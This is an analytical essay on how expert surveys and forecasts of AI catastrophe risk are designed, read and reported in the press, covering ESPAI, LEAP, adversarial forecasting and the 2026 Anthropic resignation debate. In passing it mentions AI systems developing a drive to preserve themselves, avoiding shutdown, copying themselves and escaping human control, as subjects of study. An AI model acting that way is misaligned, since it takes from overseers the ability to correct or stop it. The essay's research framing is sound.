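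The direction of forecasters' errors has also changed over time. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. Levermore found no clear error in either direction among researchers in 2023, and Todd finds that almost everyone except company leaders underestimated the pace in 2025 and 2026. These are different groups answering different questions, but their mixed results make it risky to assume that forecasters will keep underestimating progress. Forecasts are still worth considering, since *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* found that the site's combined forecasts on AI comfortably beat simple baselines.

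An official could make a moderate correction instead. LEAP's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2039. If progress is 1.5 times as fast as the panel expects, what it expects by late 2046 would happen by the end of 2039, and interpolating between its published dates raises the chance to about 32%. If she thinks the panel's pace and the faster one are equally likely, she can average the two chances and use about 26%. That increase is a reasonable response to the misses of 2025 and 2026. She should go further only if the panel still underestimates progress on questions it answered after seeing those results.

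## Whether experts can put a probability on catastrophe

Some forecasts about AI have already passed their dates, so an official can see in which direction they missed and correct a forecast date for AGI accordingly. She cannot correct a probability of catastrophe this way. No AI system has ever wiped out or subjugated a species, so there are no past cases to count, and if one did wipe out humanity, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. If people are still in charge in 2100, that outcome will favour a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 20% by odds of only 99 to 80.

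The answer also depends on what people do about the danger. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 20% if companies and governments do little and at 4% if they take strong precautions, and thinks strong precautions are 75% likely. Her overall probability is 8%. A colleague might also say 8% because he thinks precautions make no difference. They would give the same survey answer, but only her view is a reason to take precautions. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have the same problem to a lesser degree, because far fewer people would try to stop HLMI than would try to stop a catastrophe.

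### What ESPAI asks about extinction

Each ESPAI respondent gets one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, respondents estimate how likely "future AI advances" are to cause this. In the control version, they consider only "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. The 100-year version is the general question limited to the next 100 years. According to AI Impacts, the medians in 2023 were 5% for the general and 100-year versions and 10% for the control version.

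These medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the control version can't describe a more likely event than the general one. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. AI Impacts concludes only that people who give 5% to a narrower version of the event must give the broader one at least 5%.

Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the median answer to the general version rose to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%; 51% of them put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

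The doubling of the median overstates how much more worried researchers became in a year. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the mean for the general version in 2023 as 16.2%, so the mean rose by only about two points. The median moved more because people answer in round numbers, and a median has to jump from one to the next. If 2% of the 2024 respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, fewer than half would have answered 10% or more, and the median across all three versions would probably have been 5% again.

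The mean is higher than the median because a minority gives very high answers. Suppose the 49% of respondents who answered below 10% averaged 2.5%, and the 25% who answered from 10% up to 25% averaged 13%. Together they would contribute about 4.5 points to the mean of 18.2%. The most worried quarter would have to average about 53% to contribute the other 13.7 points, or about three-quarters of the mean. An official who wants to know what a typical researcher thinks should use the median. If she needs one probability to act on, there is a better case for the mean, because it counts everyone's opinion. But she should find out why the most worried quarter are so worried, since so much of the mean would come from their answers.

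Neither figure is a probability of extinction, although newspapers often report it as one. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and Grace says there is some evidence that they put only a small share of their probability on literal extinction. Extinction would take much more than permanent disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live in many places and don't all depend on the same infrastructure, so a process that destroyed the world's institutions would still need some further way to kill all the survivors.

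### Whether "5%" means 5%

People who rarely work with small probabilities may write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". A study by Karger and colleagues provides some evidence for this. Some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way, a difference that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

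Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would enter 5%. If 5% stands for less than 1%, it is also unclear what 10% or 50% stands for. She adds that she knows of only one study finding the effect, and that even if it is real, the lower numbers might be the less reliable ones. If more careful thought led to tiny probabilities, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should give lower answers than the others, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

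Her argument works well against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it up badly, but less well if they have no number in mind and choose 5% because it sounds unlikely without being absurd. The lightning example may then have given them a different starting number. Organisers could test this by showing some people common events instead, such as the 1-in-6 chance of rolling a six, and still asking for "1 in X". If the answers rose back towards 5%, the examples would have caused the earlier drop, and we could learn little about extinction from either set of answers.

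The mean hardly depends on this dispute. If every 2024 respondent who answered below 10% meant zero, the mean would fall by less than five points and still be above 13%. The mean is more vulnerable to people who write "50%" when they have no idea.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI, though they don't object to such forecasts as an academic exercise. In their view, a state that restricts what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people a justification, and "some experts said 10%" isn't one. A forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, by calculating from a model, or by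 asking the sceptic to trust her judgement, but they argue that all three fail for AI.

Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past frequencies because there are many similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by only about 20% depending on the data they use. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They acknowledge that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a perfect set of comparisons. A defender of the forecasts can add that governments also have to plan for nuclear war, even though nuclear weapons have been used in only one war. But nuclear weapons already exist and have known effects, which isn't true of superintelligent AI.

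A model can make up for missing cases if the underlying process is well understood. No human has seen an asteroid impact that threatened the species, but astronomers know how often small ones hit and can extrapolate to larger ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Researchers have no similar way to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system from its size.

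Some people have built models anyway. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculates a risk of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI. Models like this usually multiply the probabilities of several steps, which makes them very sensitive to each guess. If a disaster needs four steps, giving each a probability of 30% produces a risk of 0.8%, while giving each 60% produces 13%. Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. That describes the uncertainty fairly, but an official can't plan only for the most likely case. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 30%, it is probably below 3%, but the overall chance of disaster is about 10%.

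Even a good model might be wrong. Suppose it puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed and the true risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about one in 2,000, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters cannot use a model to calculate the probability that the same model is wrong, so those who allow for this possibility must again guess.

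The remaining basis for a probability is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by AI this century ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found speculation that anybody might offer, such as that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone.

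A good record on other questions doesn't help much, they argue, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score. The forecaster who stops at 1% does worse only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the average loss on those is about 0.00003, which is tiny compared with the random variation in the other scores.

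That calculation makes the task look harder than it has to be, because it assumes that the forecasters answer different questions and that few of the questions concern rare events. A test made up only of rare events would need far fewer questions. If somebody gives a 1% chance to 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. So organisers can catch gross exaggeration with a few hundred questions. But they can't find 300 events that resemble losing control of AI, so the lack of comparable cases is a stronger objection than the arithmetic of scoring.

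Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. Besides believers being more likely to choose AI careers, they note that in parts of the AI safety community a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. They leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a reasonable rule for passing laws, but it doesn't help establish how large the risk is.

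They fear that officials will multiply a made-up probability by an enormous loss. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which could seem to justify almost any policy, including a halt to AI development. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary, or that they would probably increase the danger, as the essay claims. The reader thought good policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high. This is a strong reply because Grace's point about implicit guesses also applies to leaving AI alone, which assumes that the risk is low.

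Another reader strengthened the essay's case by asking what people assume about prevention when they give a probability of catastrophe. Analysts can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody tries to deflect one, and they can describe climate change if nobody makes a special effort to cut emissions. AI development without safety work is much harder to imagine, because companies have to make their systems controllable to sell them.

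An example in the essay shows that numbers do have the advantage over vague words that Tetlock claims. Lina Khan, who then chaired the American Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is about a thousand times too high for the label. If she had said only that the risk was low, they might have thought she agreed with them. Officials can use probabilities to find out how far apart people are without using them to work out how many billions to spend.

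### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for the source of the disagreement by bringing together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. In this format, called an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to find out exactly where they differ. The institute recruited people because they disagreed, partly through staff at a foundation that funds work on AI risk, so the size of the gap between the two groups doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

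Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that would leave fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. At the start, the median forecast was 25% among the worried participants and 0.10% among the sceptics. After eight weeks of reading, written discussion and video calls, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

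Lack of effort is less likely to explain this result than the similar one from the 2022 tournament. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Some of the small change in estimates had nothing to do with the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk, which changed their view of what people would do but not of how dangerous AI is.

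Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. One of the best was whether tests by METR, then called ARC Evals, would show that AI could operate by itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Even if participants agree on everything that happens by 2030, they will probably still disagree about catastrophe.

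The sceptics and the worried participants were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried participant 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Most sceptics therefore saw some danger in AI, but they expected it to take longer to become far more capable than people, and doubted that it would be able to kill everyone. The two groups also had different starting points, and no test result in 2030 can show which is better. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large animals that died out after humans arrived.

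Some of the disagreement may not matter to an official. One sceptic thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die called for the same response as a 25% chance. An official who agrees can act without knowing which group is right, but would still have to decide how much to give up for safety.

### Familiarity with safety research

Severin Field, who interviewed 25 researchers about automating AI research, had earlier tested the simpler explanation that many experts don't worry because they don't know the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), he surveyed 111 people, mostly academics, about their beliefs and which technical terms they knew. He sorted their beliefs into two clusters: AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and AI as an agent that may develop a drive to preserve itself.

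Many respondents didn't know AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, like staying switched on. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of it, but the results show that 21% knew it at least fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

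Learning the terms would not necessarily make people worry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. In addition, 9% of the sample worked on AI safety, many of them recruited through a fellowship in the field. They know the terms from their work, and they disagreed far more strongly than academics did with the claim that the risks are overstated. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on Field's five-point familiarity scale, and the standard deviation of the scores was 1.3, their presence alone would produce a correlation of about −0.19.

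Field also randomly assigned each person a short text to read, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. This is slight evidence against the idea that ignorance explains the disagreement, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test and only 87 people reached this part of the study.

The survey also shows that experts can be both concerned and sceptical. Among respondents, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% but keeps hearing that it is 20% could reasonably hold both views.

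### Different questions about danger

A survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2024 seems to contradict ESPAI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked respondents to write down the one thing that worried them most about AI, and sorted 3,718 replies into about 50 categories. Only 3.4% of the replies were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and they criticise ESPAI for treating respondents as if they had special access to the future.

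The figure is low partly because related concerns had their own categories. Keeping AI aligned with human values or under control accounted for 4.0% of the replies, and people losing power to AI accounted for 1.0%. Even if none of these categories overlapped, the total would be 8.4%, so existential risk was still a minority worry.

But a person can consider a danger quite likely without it being her main worry. If a hundred researchers all saw a 10% chance of disempowerment and a 90% chance that misinformation would damage elections, they might all name misinformation as their main worry. None of their answers to the open question would then mention existential risk, but their median estimate in ESPAI would be 10%. Portfolio reports a similar pattern in ESPAI itself, where 83% of respondents in 2024 had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information,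 compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Answers to the open question still help us interpret ESPAI's numbers. Most people would consider a 10% chance of extinction far worse than a flood of fake videos. If researchers who give such a probability worry more about the videos, they may be thinking of a distant future or of something milder than extinction, or they may not take their own number very seriously.

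Other studies report high probabilities because they set a lower threshold for catastrophe. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. The panel gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no new action. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the others. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, so five years of losses at that rate would count as catastrophic if AI caused them, even with no deaths.

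The panel gave its highest figure, 21.5%, to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or copying itself. Assuming companies and governments took cost-effective precautions, the panel lowered this to 12%, and the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. The experts therefore thought much of the danger depended on what people did. But each expert could imagine different precautions, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of any particular policy.

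Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall probability, because the risks are probably linked and a single cyberattack could count under several of them. Treating the risks as independent, with exactly a 10% chance each, would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%.

LEAP asked about two further kinds of disaster. The table compares all these studies, using figures from the Forecasting Research Institute for LEAP.

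| Study | Outcome | By | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | No limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Adversarial collaboration | Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | Medians 0.12% and 20% |
| LEAP | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| LEAP | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |
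| Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar harm | 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Existential risk named as the main worry | No limit | 3.4% of replies |

Most of these results are compatible, because one person could give the typical answer to each question without contradicting herself. She might think a costly accident likely by 2050, think the death of a tenth of humanity unlikely by 2100, and write "misuse" when asked for her main worry.

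Accounting for definitions doesn't remove every conflict, however. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller kind of AI event would happen by 2031, assuming it happens by 2050. Multiplying that by the 62% chance of it happening by 2050 gives roughly 16%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a single category of risk by 2030, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very high estimates can raise, and they include damage to institutions, which LEAP leaves out. Those differences may explain the gap, or the panels may simply disagree.

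### Why language models say 10%

In November 2026, Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for researchers in 2023. Such close agreement would be impressive if the models were independent experts.

The models aren't independent, because developers train them on much the same text, which includes reports of expert surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If 241 students read a poll's result in the same newspaper and repeat it, they don't count as 241 extra respondents. Their agreement isn't evidence that the poll was right, because they would agree even if it was wrong.

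The models probably didn't just copy the 10% from ESPAI's latest round, because AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, when half the models were already at least six months old. But earlier rounds had produced medians of 5% and 10%, and the models had many other published estimates to absorb. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This might be because more capable models assess the danger better, or only because they have absorbed more of what people write about it. Kauk suggests testing this by keeping published estimates out of a model's training data and checking whether it still gives 10%.

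## How surveys and interviews are used in public disputes about AI danger

People also repeat published estimates, often to win an argument. Before they had many surveys to quote, they quoted lists of names. In his 2015 Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, Scott Alexander answered a list by the writer Ramez Naam with a "counter-list" of eminent researchers who had warned about superintelligent AI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) presents nine experts who think AI could kill everyone very soon.

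A list of experts who hold a view shows that the view has qualified supporters, but not whether they are common. If only 1% of the roughly 15,300 eligible researchers invited to ESPAI's 2024 round held some view, that would be 153 people, enough for 17 separate lists of nine. A survey can show whether a view is rare, as long as its organisers ask about the claim in dispute.

### A poll about dates and a headline about danger

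In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought journalists were making too much of long-term risks, and he blamed Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the AAAI, the leading association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are researchers with long records of achievement. The survey's only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...".

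Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

Etzioni had not asked the fellows about threats. Two fellows who expected superintelligence in 2045 had to choose the same answer even if one thought it would probably kill everyone and the other thought it would cure cancer. He inferred the fellows' views on danger from their predicted dates by calling anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Without that assumption, only the 20 fellows who answered "never" had given any sign that they weren't worried about superintelligence.

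Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had taken part in the poll and chosen "more than 25 years". Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts don't worry about AI, although Russell is one of the best-known people who do. Dafoe and Russell point out that Etzioni's reasoning would also let governments ignore climate change.

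They also argue that Etzioni's results agree with Bostrom's. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median respondent gave even odds of human-level machines around 2040–2050. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, so most people with that opinion would have answered "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant after 2041. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reports that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell also found the two surveys similar.

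Dafoe and Russell took their evidence about danger from Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" for humanity. The survey asked directly about danger, but Dafoe and Russell combined the two categories in a way that suited their argument. Somebody who gave 14% to "on balance bad" and 1% to catastrophe counts towards their majority, although she thinks an existential catastrophe is very unlikely. The figure shows that many leading researchers saw a real chance of harm, but the title of the reply suggests more than that.

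Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said that both sides wanted to judge the risk from data and that his article had offered some, but he didn't explain how people's answers about dates could show what they thought about danger.

If a newspaper had claimed in 2016 that leading researchers expected superintelligence within a decade, his poll could have settled that dispute, since none of the 80 did. They seem to have been right. The ten years ended in March 2026, and according to Playtech, only 5.9% of the researchers Cybernews polled that October thought superintelligence already existed.

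### Newspapers and the 5% figure

AI Impacts published its 2023 survey in early January 2024, and newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, and the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

Reporting "half of respondents gave at least 5%" as "researchers say 5%" makes a divided field look united. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey and the median is 10%. All of them may have said 10%, or only ten may have, with 45 saying 0% and 45 saying 50%. The headline "Experts say 10%" would be fair in the first case, but in the second, 90 of the 100 researchers gave a different number.

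Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the critics' objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to take the survey after reading the questions. He complained that they were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Some questions did require that assumption, but the ones that produced the 5% figure were about "future AI advances" and did not, so a respondent who thought HLMI impossible could have answered 0%.

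Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without saying how it would happen. His complaint about clarity is reasonable, but a clearer question wouldn't necessarily have produced a lower estimate. When the organisers named a cause, people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%.

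Van Erven also called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that hides urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that different concerns "add together" as reasons to be careful. This dispute is about the effect of publishing the results, so respondents' answers cannot settle it. Someone would have to check whether newspapers and governments paid less attention to problems like discrimination after the extinction figures came out.

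Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't included the main conferences on AI and ethics. Their absence probably didn't change the median answer of 5%. If the team had added 200 ethics researchers to its 2,778 respondents and all of them had answered 0%, the new median would have been at about the 46th percentile of the original answers, which was also 5%. Mitchell ignored her own invitation because she was busy and doesn't usually respond to strangers who ask her to do more work. Dietterich stayed away because of his opinions about the survey. His kind of reason biases results, unlike Mitchell's, but two people are too few to show how common it is.

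Grace told the magazine that it matters whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. This is a modest but good defence of surveying them, because even if every respondent is wrong about the future, a survey can refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried.

### Dismissing a survey by its funder

Some critics said AI Impacts couldn't be neutral because it had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, which support work on existential risk. Grace conceded that the criticism was "hard to head off". She pointed out that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and said her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

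A funder can influence which questions a team asks, how it words them and whom it invites. That is a good reason to read the questionnaire, which is public, but not to ignore the answers, because nobody paid the 2,778 researchers to give a particular answer, such as 5%. People who reject a survey because of its funder's interests would, to be consistent, also have to reject Etzioni's poll, since he ran an institute that builds AI.

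A better check is to compare surveys whose organisers have different backers. The Cybernews poll also asked its 103 researchers about the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century. More than four in ten gave at least 10%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* In ESPAI's 2024 round, 51% gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment. The two questions differ, and 103 people are too few for a precise comparison, but the result doesn't suggest that AI Impacts manufactured the concern.

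People who think the risk is exaggerated can also quote a survey. A University College London team found that only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Karanam, who was on the team, answers the question in the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". As with Etzioni's poll, the headline answers a question that nobody asked the respondents. A reader who saw only her title and ESPAI's headlines would think one of the two teams must be wrong.

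### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote on X that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its designers intend), agreed with him and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports that their colleague Samuel Marks said more senior employees are generally more concerned.

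Axios called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", which is true of Hubinger's probability. But Coxon and Marks were mainly describing their colleagues' beliefs, which a survey of the companies' staff could check. It could show whether most employees share the fear and whether senior employees are more afraid than junior ones.

Journalists mostly compared Hubinger with other famous people instead. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* placed him beside Geoffrey Hinton, who has estimated a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk, who has put it as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, who gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Amodei's phrase could cover much milder outcomes than extinction, and only Hubinger's figure came with a ten-year limit. Hinton endorsed the ten-year version that week on the BBC. According to International Business Times Australia's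 *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", a caveat that is easily lost when people quote the number.

Details of the estimate changed within days. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* puts the estimate at more than 10% "this decade", combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The newspaper also attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic", although the number was Hubinger's alone.

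The Czech site SMARTmania did use a survey, reporting the warnings from laboratory staff alongside ESPAI's median of 10% and mean of 18%. On those figures, Hubinger looks like a typical researcher. But ESPAI's question has no deadline and includes disempowerment as well as extinction. Suppose a respondent who answered 10% thinks that a quarter of the risk falls before late 2036, and that half of that portion is a risk of extinction. Her probability for the event Hubinger described would be 10% × ¼ × ½, or 1.25%, less than an eighth of his. Other respondents may expect a disaster sooner, and opinions may have changed since they answered in December 2024. ESPAI therefore shows that giving 10% to some kind of AI disaster isn't unusual among researchers, but it can't show whether Hubinger is an outlier.

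New endorsements from people who were already worried about AI are weak evidence that more people are worried. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano has worked on AI safety for at least a decade, so his support is evidence that some already worried people now expect trouble sooner.

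### Whether the fear is marketing

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and many people read Hubinger's post as an advertisement for a product so powerful it could end the world. Others thought the big companies wanted rules that would keep smaller rivals out. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) presents the view of the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who calls the companies' warnings "a ploy for regulatory capture" and wants the companies held liable under existing laws.

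Surveys can test part of the claim that fear of AI is only marketing, because if it were, people with nothing to sell shouldn't share it. The results don't fit the idea that companies invented the fear. In December 2024, long before Anthropic's share sale, half of ESPAI's respondents, few of whom work at the leading companies, gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. In the University College London survey, about the same proportion of respondents in industry and in universities named existential risk as their main worry.

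Gebru could accept all of this and still be right about regulatory capture, because a company can use a fear that its employees sincerely hold. Finding out whether it does would require examining its lobbying rather than its employees' beliefs.

In late September, the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with staff at AI laboratories, partly to answer the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. A Reuters article in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes the project as an attempt to reach the public beyond social media. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% at least and calls that number "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss.

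Only one of the 12 people in the published videos had worked at Anthropic, so Anthropic's share sale can't explain what the other 11 said. However, OpenAI and Google also gain when people think their products are powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her, according to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

These videos can't show how common an opinion is, because Palisade says the sample isn't representative, and Palisade broadly agrees with Coxon. By the end of September it had released 12 of its 22 recordings, and viewers couldn't know whether the other ten speakers were calmer. The interviews do refute the claim that no one inside OpenAI or Google DeepMind is worried. Viewers can also examine the speakers' reasons. Irving, for example, told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate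 before slowing down, and that one of them could slow down by itself.

A survey of staff at the leading companies would be far more useful for judging Coxon's claim. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is planning an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and intends to verify respondents' employment through its recruitment routes. Worried employees may be more eager than others to answer a whistleblowing group's survey, so the results could overstate how common concern is.

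AIWI has also promised not to compare companies, which should reassure people who don't want to make their employer look bad. But readers therefore won't learn whether Coxon was right that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than OpenAI's. AIWI could still test Marks's claim if it asks about seniority.

### One small poll, several headlines

Cybernews ran its poll online from 1 to 9 October, about three weeks after Coxon's resignation. The 103 respondents had all published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer-reviewed. News sites ran different stories based on their answers.

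| Source | Emphasis | Result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Journal | Alarm over self-improving AI and catastrophe | More than half want to slow or stop frontier development |
| Alliancy | Researchers mainly fear how people use AI | 37.9% name malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years |
| Playtech | Researchers call for a slowdown | Almost 40% want to slow development |

Each of these results is in the poll, but an optimist could have written just as accurately that 48.5% of respondents expect AI to be good for humanity in the long run and 29.1% expect it to be bad.

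According to the subheading in Alliancy, nearly two-thirds of researchers consider a major risk to humanity plausible within five years. The question was about an AI system that can improve itself, so someone who thinks such a system is 20 years away could have said yes without expecting any danger by 2031. About half of those two-thirds chose only "somewhat plausible".

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, takes the poll as a sign that unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". One poll can't show a change, and ESPAI had found widespread concern years earlier. The poll also can't reliably show that most researchers want a slowdown. About 55% of respondents wanted to slow or suspend development, but even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the true share could have been anywhere from about 45% to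 65%.

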